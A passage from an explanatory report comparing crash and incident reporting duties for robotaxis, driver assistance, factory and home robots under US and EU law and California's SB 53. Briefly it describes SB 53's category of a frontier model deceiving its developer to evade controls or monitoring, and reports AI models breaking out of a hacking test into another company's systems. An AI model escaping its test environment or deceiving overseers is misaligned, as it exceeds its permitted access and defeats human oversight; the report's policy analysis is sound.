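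Consumer Reports supported the renewal and asked NHTSA to adopt a strong presumption that details of a crash on a public road are not confidential. It also asked NHTSA to require a company to look for reportable crashes if its cars can send the necessary data. NHTSA replied that "notice" already covers information from any source. That does not address the Ford crashes, because no information about them had reached Ford. Under the current rule, a carmaker can reduce the number of crashes it has to report by building cars that send it less data.

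NHTSA also rejected requests to collect data on mileage and near misses. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

### What Cruise left out

The order depends on companies describing their own crashes honestly. Cruise, then GM's robotaxi subsidiary, failed to do this in October 2023.

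On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it would after an ordinary crash. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, as did the follow-up ten days later. Cruise employees already knew about the dragging from the car's video. They played the video in online meetings with officials, but a law firm Cruise hired later found that connection problems had interrupted it and that the employees had not described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It obtained the full video and, on 24 October,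 suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. California's utilities regulator had already collected $112,500. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, but the suspension probably cost far more. Cruise took its whole driverless fleet off American roads, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

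In November 2023 Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that decides what the car does after a collision. NHTSA could hardly have assessed that software from a report that left out the car's second movement.

Some commenters on the 2026 renewal proposed independent verification of crash reports. NHTSA declined because verification would slow the reports down and the agency already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. Cruise's omission came to light through another agency, which supports NHTSA's argument. But it helped that the crash happened in the middle of a city and drew several agencies' attention. A false account of a crash on an empty road at night might go undetected for much longer.

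### Tesla's redacted crash narratives

Tesla has made its crash reports harder for outsiders to check. In the data published up to early 2026, it claimed confidentiality for the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, so a redaction notice appears in their place. Waymo's narratives from the same period are public.

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin since the service began in June 2025, according to Electrek's count. The cars generally carried an employee to monitor them. Fourteen is a small number to draw conclusions from, because a fleet with a true average of anywhere from 8 to 23 crashes over that period could plausibly have produced it. The count also includes both crashes the robotaxi caused and crashes in which someone else drove into it. A written description of each crash would usually help readers tell them apart.

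The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 for redacted information about crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla opposed disclosure in a 2025 court filing, arguing that competitors could use the data to work out how well each version of its hardware and software performed and how many crashes each version had been in.

That may well be true, but safety researchers need the same information. A company could reasonably withhold how its software weighs one sensor against another, but a statement that the car reversed into a parked van is much less clearly a trade secret. A narrower rule, close to what Consumer Reports proposed, would let companies remove technical details from the narrative but not the sequence of events.

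### From reports to a recall

NHTSA's investigators usually start with a preliminary evaluation, in which they ask the company for information. If the problem looks serious, they move to an engineering analysis, which can end in a recall. Members of the public can also petition NHTSA to investigate a defect. The agency can open a recall query if an earlier fix may not have worked.

NHTSA uses crash reports filed under the order in several of these investigations. When it opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, a developer of automated cars, it listed the numbers of the reports it relied on, so anyone can look them up. In March 2026 it moved a Tesla investigation to the engineering stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles with Full Self-Driving. The suspected defect is that the system may not detect when poor visibility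 has degraded its performance, and so may not warn the driver in time.

Dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash has to reach the agency some other way.

#### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened the case on 9 October with *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The evidence includes three videos from social media. NHTSA lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

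NHTSA has so far agreed only to decide whether to grant the petition. In a separate audit, announced in September, it is checking whether the Cybercab meets federal standards. Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, but the allegation is serious even without a crash. If one car enters a school zone at 20 mph and another at 30 mph, and both brake equally hard from the same point, the faster car is still travelling at about 22 mph where the slower one stops.

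Tesla's cars presumably record their speed and location, so it would be easier for Tesla than for NHTSA to calculate the share of trips through active school zones that exceeded the speed limit. The order doesn't require Tesla to do this, but NHTSA can demand such data if it grants the petition.

#### comma.ai's add-on driver assistance

Comma.ai sells a $999 device that attaches to the windscreen of an ordinary car and takes over its steering and cruise control. The device runs openpilot, the company's open-source driver-assistance software. NHTSA opened an investigation after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from the Chinese motor-industry outlet 汽车商业评论, reports that the agency opened the preliminary evaluation on 21 September and that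 it covers three generations of the device, about 30,000 units in total.

In the five crashes, the cars may have failed to respond properly to a vehicle in the same lane that was stationary, slow or merging. Comma.ai warns on its website that openpilot may perform poorly with stationary vehicles ahead, and says the company deliberately limits how hard the software can brake. It expects the driver to step in. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that carmakers' own systems have long had trouble with stopped vehicles too, and that Tesla and Ford have faced similar investigations.

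The main difficulty in the case is identifying whose software was driving, because openpilot is open source and anyone can modify it and share the result. NHTSA's investigators think that some of the crashes, at least one of them fatal, may have involved modified versions. In what appears to be that fatal crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 with a variant called FrogPilot hit a parked police car that had its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back seat died.

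If the fault was in comma.ai's original software, the company can issue an update. If a volunteer introduced it in a variant, comma.ai may be unable to fix cars that no longer run its version. The volunteer would have had no duty to report the crash unless NHTSA had named them in its crash-reporting order. Toyota built the car but not the system added to steer it. That system may have been switched on without controlling the car, so investigators need the logs before they can blame comma.ai, the volunteer or Toyota.

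#### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system on 17 October 2025, after media reports about a Waymo car in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car had driven around the bus as children were getting off. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.

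The Austin school district later documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles that ran software releases from 20 August up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. In its recall report, published by NHTSA, the defective product is the software. This kind of recall doesn't require a visit to a garage. Waymo told NHTSA that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November, 23 days before it filed the recall.

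The violations continued, and the Austin district reported another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

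The update could have made incidents less frequent even if a majority happened after it, because the later period was about four times as long. About 89 days passed between the first faulty release and the completed fix, and another 354 between the fix and the query. With 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the daily rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. To judge the update properly, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period, which depends on fleet size and school holidays.

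A lower rate might still not be enough, since a recall is supposed to remove the defect. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is weak evidence because a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

Waymo could test the fix more directly. Suppose the old software illegally passed one stopped bus in 500. By the rule of three, the company would need about 15,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the new rate was below one in 5,000. It could run many of these in simulation, but it would have to show that the simulated buses and children were realistic.

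A simulation of the driving model alone could also miss part of the cause. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported a 2026 case in Austin in which the car stopped behind the bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past the extended stop arms. If the operator gave bad advice, or the car misunderstood good advice, retraining the model to recognise buses would not solve the problem. NHTSA allowed for causes outside the model in its earlier request for information, which covered software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle".

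NHTSA queries ordinary recalls too. In October 2026 it opened a query into a Ford software update after five owners complained that their rear-view camera images still froze. Engineers can often trace a frozen image to a particular piece of code, but with a learned model they may have to infer from thousands of encounters whether the fault is gone. A recall usually counts as complete once every vehicle has the remedy. Waymo reached 100% completion before it filed the paperwork, which showed that every car had the new software but not that the software had fixed the fault.

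### Reporting under the UN rules

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer reports to the authority that approved its vehicle. This duty already exists for driver assistance. Regulation 171, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, requires the manufacturer to notify the authority "as soon as practical" when it learns of a safety-critical occurrence, if the system was on within the previous five seconds. The alliance wanted NHTSA to adopt the same five-second window.

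Regulation 185 will extend in-service monitoring and reporting to automated driving systems. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are an example of such a scheme, with reporting deadlines that depend on urgency. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of a safety-critical occurrence without delay, report within a month on certain problems they have to remedy, and file a broader report every year. The American order requires reports of individual crashes but has no equivalent of the yearly report, so NHTSA has to look for patterns itself.

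The authority can also reconsider the approval it granted, a power that NHTSA lacks. The European Commission's proposal to link problems on the road to a review of the approval would strengthen this power. But approval authorities have no tradition of publishing each crash in a monthly spreadsheet, so outsiders may learn less in Europe than in the United States.

Proposals for Regulation 185 in October 2026 dealt with near-miss indicators and confidentiality. A typical near-miss indicator is the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 10 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If regulators set the threshold at 1.5 seconds, this would count as a near miss only if the car came within 7.5 metres at the same speed.

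The definition would need care, because a car that fails to see a pedestrian would record nothing, which is also a problem with counts of emergency braking. Passing a school bus might not count either if no child was close to the car. Regulators would have to list traffic violations separately to catch the behaviour in the Tesla and Waymo cases.

Deciding whether to keep reports confidential is harder for near misses than for crashes, because people outside the company may not know that a near miss took place. A manufacturer is more likely to report embarrassing events in full if its competitors can't read the reports. But if the reports are secret, the public has to trust the authority to act on them. Publishing the number of near misses for each manufacturer, with the distance driven, would be a reasonable compromise.

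### What the reports leave out about the model

A crash report contains little about the network that was driving. The American form has a field for the version of the driving system, but this is one of three items that a company can keep from the public. Companies are also not required to update this field if they learn something new.

Carmakers replace their driving models so often that crash counts alone can mislead. Suppose a fleet drives 40 million miles on one version, with eight crashes, and 5 million miles on the next, with four. The second version has half as many crashes but four times the crash rate. To notice this, an outsider would need to know which version was involved in each crash and how many miles the fleet drove on each version. The public data may not identify the version and never includes the mileage for each one.

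A version name may not be precise enough to identify a particular release. "Fifth-generation" covers every release Waymo has put on those cars, including the faulty ones and the ones meant to fix them. Waymo's recall report was more useful because it gave the release dates.

The order also doesn't require companies to explain why the model made its mistake. The recordings used in training may have contained too few stopped buses, or a later round of training may have damaged a skill the model once had. Investigators would benefit from knowing whether the previous version fails in the same scene, and whether the company had a test for that scene before the crash. Companies can often compare the two versions by replaying the recorded sensor data through both. NHTSA can demand the results once it has opened an investigation, but it has to decide without them whether to open one.

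Asking for the exact software release and the result of such a replay would add perhaps a few hours of work to each serious report. Some causes would still be unknown. Japan has warned the UN group that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash involving an end-to-end model. In those cases a company can still retrain the model on similar scenes, but since it can't explain the fault, it has to show by testing that the new version is safer.

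## Reporting injuries and failures of robots and factory models

No regulator collects reports on robots and factory machines the way NHTSA collects crash reports on cars. When a robot injures someone, the duty to report depends mainly on whether that person was at work or at home, and hardly ever on whether a learned model controlled the robot.

### Workplace injuries in the United States

American employers report serious injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator. The eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* requires them to report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay for treatment within 24 hours. A lost fingertip counts as an amputation even without bone loss. A hospital stay only for observation doesn't count, so an employer might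 not have to report a concussion caused by a humanoid robot.

The robot's maker has no duty under this rule. The employer must give its own name, the place and time, the type of injury, the victims' names and a brief description. It does not have to name the robot's maker or software. "Robot struck employee" would be an adequate description whether the robot was a 1990s welding arm or a humanoid running a vision-language-action model.

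*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents that hurt 66 people, most of whom lost fingers or broke bones in the head or torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

The accident reports don't include the number of robots in use, so nobody can turn the figure of about ten accidents a year into a rate. OSHA's public data also leave out states that run their own workplace-safety programmes, such as California. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health complained in 2019 that robot injuries had no standard classification codes, Claims Journal (2019) reported. Investigators in Washington state therefore search injury records for keywords, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*,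 and *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) used the same method on insurance claims. Searching for "robot" misses accidents where the report uses only another word for the machine, such as "palletiser".

These data would take a long time to reveal a problem with learned models. Suppose such models control 2% of the robots in American workplaces, and those robots injure people as often as other robots do. If OSHA receives ten reports of robot accidents a year, one report every five years would involve a learned model. If the robots with learned models were five times as dangerous, OSHA would receive one such report a year, and it probably wouldn't mention the model.

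### Home robots

A robot that hurts somebody at home comes under consumer law. In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act gives manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers 24 hours to report a product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The 24 hours start when a company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure whether it must report normally has up to ten working days to investigate first.

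Unlike OSHA's rule, this one doesn't require an injury. A near miss can be enough if it reveals a dangerous defect, but the company decides whether it does, and that is harder to judge with a learned model. A line of code that makes every robot open its hand on a certain command is an obvious defect, but the maker may regard it as ordinary error if a model misjudges its grip once in 50,000 attempts. At that rate, 10,000 robots that each pick up 20 things a day would drop four objects a day in total, some of them hot or sharp.

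The CPSC generally has to keep these company reports confidential until it announces a recall or takes similar action. Owners can post their own reports on the agency's public website, SaferProducts.gov, even if the product hasn't yet hurt anyone. The site is one of the few official places where the public could read about a near miss with a home robot, though an owner can seldom tell whether the model, a sensor or a motor was at fault.

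The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, imposes a reporting duty more like the one in the American crash-reporting order. A manufacturer that learns its product has killed someone or seriously harmed their health must notify, without undue delay, the authority in the country where the accident happened. It must identify the product and describe the circumstances if it knows them. The duty covers consumer products that are also regulated as machinery, so it should cover a household humanoid. The EU publishes alerts about dangerous products, but not each accident report.

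### Accidents with machinery in the EU

EU law divides the duty to report injuries from factory robots between the employer and the robot's maker. Employers must keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three days, and report accidents according to national rules. In Germany, for example, an employer has three days to report such an injury to its accident insurer.

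The maker has no general duty to report each accident. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, it must immediately inform national authorities if it considers that one of its machines presents a risk. As with reports to the CPSC, the maker must first reach a conclusion about the product. It may lack the facts to do so, because employers report accidents to an insurer or labour inspector, who may never tell the maker. If a humanoid stumbles into a worker, the factory might treat it as bad luck, but a maker that heard of similar accidents from ten factories would recognise a pattern.

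### Article 73 of the AI Act

The AI Act has a reporting duty of its own, designed for failures of AI. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

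- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four require something to have gone wrong already, so a robot arm that misses a worker's head by a centimetre doesn't count.

| Event | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
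|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident or reasonably likely did. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

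The reporting period can start before the provider knows about the incident, because under the article it can also run from when the "deployer", the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. If a warehouse told a robot maker about an injury nine days after learning of it, the maker could have only six days left to report it, or one day if someone had died.

The provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This matters particularly for learned models, because a provider that retrained its model and overwrote the old version would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Storing a copy of the old parameters costs very little and would let investigators run both versions on the same scene.

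The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the European Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the public. The Commission's draft guidance on the article lists transparency and public trust among the aims of reporting (European Commission, 2025). Publishing at least a summary of each case would serve those aims better than keeping reports confidential between companies and authorities.

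Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it arguably covers no system yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. It could apply to some engineering models from December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts from August 2028. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so under Article 73 their makers will need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

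Article 73 will no longer apply to machinery, which has moved to Section B. The European Union instead requires the Commission to reflect Article 73 in the new machinery requirements due by 2 August 2028. Article 73 would have started to apply to high-risk machinery on that date, so robot makers gain no extra time if the Commission meets its deadline.

The wording may still weaken the duty to report. The Commission has to put its requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which mostly sets out how to design and build a safe machine. A duty to report accidents to an authority doesn't fit well there, and the word "reflected" doesn't oblige the Commission to copy the deadlines. The requirements will also cover only high-risk AI. If a safety controller keeps a maker's model out of that category, the maker would avoid the duty even if the robot injured somebody while operating within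 the controller's limits.

### Critical safety incidents in California

Frontier labs already have a reporting duty in California under SB 53. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
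- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

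An injury to one person can be enough for the first and third categories, even though catastrophic risk means harm on a far larger scale. The fourth category doesn't require any harm, so in effect it requires companies to report near misses, which neither OSHA's rule nor Article 73 does. It doesn't apply to deception during a test designed to provoke deception.

SB 53 would still rarely apply to a robot accident. The robot maker's own model is almost certainly below the compute threshold. If the robot uses a frontier lab's model as its planner, the lab would have to report an injury only if it resulted from a loss of control, and a robot mistaking a person for a sack probably wouldn't count as a loss of control. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller foundation models but doesn't require it.

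The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Anyone can file a report through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so an engineer who saw a frontier model evade its monitoring could report it without waiting for the company to do so.

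Labs sometimes disclose more than they have to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), which considers the incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. Regulators now pay attention to such cases, as Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If a robot maker's model behaved just as unexpectedly in the company's own laboratory without hurting anyone, the company would generally have no regulator to report it to.

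### One mistake in five settings

Suppose a robotaxi, a car with driver assistance, a factory humanoid or a home robot runs into a crouching person because its learned model mistook them for a sack of cement. The collision breaks the person's leg, and they spend three nights in hospital for treatment.

In the fifth setting, an engineering model processes a photograph of a loading bay, misidentifies a maintenance worker as a sack and infers that nobody works there. It then writes control code that lets a conveyor start without checking the area. Months later, the conveyor breaks another worker's leg.

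| Setting | Who reports in the United States | Who reports in the EU | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | The operator or developer tells NHTSA within five days | The manufacturer tells the approval authority without delay | In the US, that automated driving was involved, though the company may hide the narrative |
| Car with driver assistance | The carmaker tells NHTSA within five days of hearing about it | The carmaker tells the approval authority as soon as practical | In the US, that driver assistance was involved |
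| Factory humanoid | The employer tells OSHA within 24 hours | The employer follows national rules (in Germany, three days to tell its insurer) | That a robot was involved, if the employer's description mentions it |
| Home robot | The maker or seller tells the CPSC within 24 hours of having reportable information | The maker tells the national authority without undue delay | Usually nothing until a recall, unless the owner posts an account |
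| Machine with generated code | The employer tells OSHA within 24 hours | The employer follows national rules | Almost certainly nothing about the model |

NHTSA's spreadsheets come closest to giving the public information about the model, but they show only that an automated system was on, not what kind of software it used. Injuries are hardest to trace to a model when it generated the machine's code. If a conveyor starts at the wrong time, the employer may not know that a model wrote the program, or which version did. The model's supplier may never hear about the injury and so be unable to warn other customers whose machines run similar code.

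OSHA normally doesn't require employers to report motor vehicle accidents on public roads, but it does if they happen in a construction work zone. If a robotaxi hits a road worker there, the worker's employer must tell OSHA within 24 hours and the robotaxi company must tell NHTSA within five days, but neither has to mention the other's report.

If the person jumps clear, the robotaxi company and the carmaker have nothing to report to NHTSA, and neither employer has anything to report to OSHA. The home robot's maker must tell the CPSC if the near miss reveals a sufficiently dangerous defect, and in the EU a machine's maker must tell the authorities if it concludes that the machine presents a risk. In both cases, the company will report the near miss only if it learns of it and decides that it was more than a one-off.

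### Two near misses that became public

An engineer testing a Unitree robot in China narrowly escaped serious injury when it kicked out and almost hit the engineer in the face, according to *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό* (2026), published on 13 September by the Greek news site iefimerida.gr. News coverage can alert people to a problem, but an investigator would need the robot's logs to tell whether a learned model, a faulty sensor or a person with a remote control caused the kick.

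The other case is the alleged near miss at Figure, in which a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator next to an employee. It became public in November 2025 because the company's former safety chief sued over his dismissal, and outsiders might never have heard about it otherwise. Figure denies his allegations.

OSHA's rule would not have required a report of either event, since nobody was hurt. Regulators therefore depend on journalists, leaks and lawsuits to learn about warning signs before an injury. Those sources are more likely to reveal dramatic failures than quiet ones, such as a robot leaving medicine beside a baby.

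### Voluntary databases

Several public databases record harm from AI. The AI Incident Database takes most of its reports from the press and accepts submissions from anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers news stories automatically. The European Commission wants its own reporting scheme to align with the OECD's. A shared format would help researchers compare cases, but it wouldn't add details that journalists didn't have.

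The Machine Record, an independent register, covers robots as well as vehicles and has stricter rules on sources. It requires two independent websites for cases known from the news, but a single document from a regulator or court is enough. The entry *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* is based on a single OSHA record from February 2019. A worker troubleshooting a laser had entered the machine and closed its interlocked door before the arm struck. The register lists the location as "not established".

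The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a fatal accident in March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robotic cell, asked the operator to restart the equipment and watched two full cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on the worker's head. The accident shows how a person may come to trust a robot after watching it behave predictably. That trust could be more dangerous with a learned controller, because the robot may move differently from one cycle to the next.

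However, a register can only include what its sources recorded, so the robot's software will be missing if the employer didn't note it. These databases also don't show how many robots worked without incident, and a company whose robots work in public will appear in them more often than one whose robots work behind factory walls. They are useful for finding kinds of failure that a test team hadn't thought of, but they are a poor basis for deciding which robot is safest.

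### Near-miss reporting and the objections to it

Aviation has the best-known model for better reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme that lets American pilots, controllers and mechanics report near misses. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, which makes it easier for pilots to be frank.

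A similar scheme for robots would need good records. In 2017 the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to record its sensor data and decisions. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty is narrower, covering only software that performs a safety function.

A scheme could start with protective stops, because safety controllers already detect them. Most stops of the box-packing arm described earlier would be routine, such as when a worker fetches a glove. A stop with the moving arm within 30 centimetres of the worker would be worth reporting, along with the software version and the hours worked. If such near misses were 100 times as common as severe injuries, a type of robot that severely injured one worker a year would produce about two reports a week.

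Companies have good reasons to be wary of reporting near misses. If the same robot later hurt somebody, the report could become evidence that the company knew about the danger. It might even be the most damaging document in the lawsuit, even if the company had reported the near miss promptly and fixed the fault. Barez points out that product-liability and consumer-protection law is still untested on injuries by AI-powered robots, so a company's lawyers can't easily estimate how much a candid report could cost.

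Legislators could reduce this risk by barring the use of such reports in court while leaving the underlying logs available to an injured person. American consumer law already gives companies limited protection by letting them report to the CPSC while denying that their products are defective. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape liability for a known danger just by reporting it.

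One confidentiality objection is that competitors could learn a robot's weaknesses from the reports. Tesla made much the same argument against releasing its crash data. Customers may also object, because a recording of a near miss in a factory shows their products, layout and staff. Written summaries would solve most of the customers' problem, but concealing the maker from competitors is harder in a young industry. If only three companies have humanoids in American warehouses, a report that a two-legged robot dropped a container on a ramp may identify the maker even without a name.

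Definitions would cause disputes too. DLA Piper notes that industry has broadly criticised the AI Act's terms for serious incidents as undefined or vague, and a near miss is harder to define than an injury. A distance threshold works for a swinging arm, but it would miss a robot that puts medicine beside a baby, because the robot completes its task without coming too close to anyone or recording a stop. Somebody in the house would have to notice the medicine and know where to report it.
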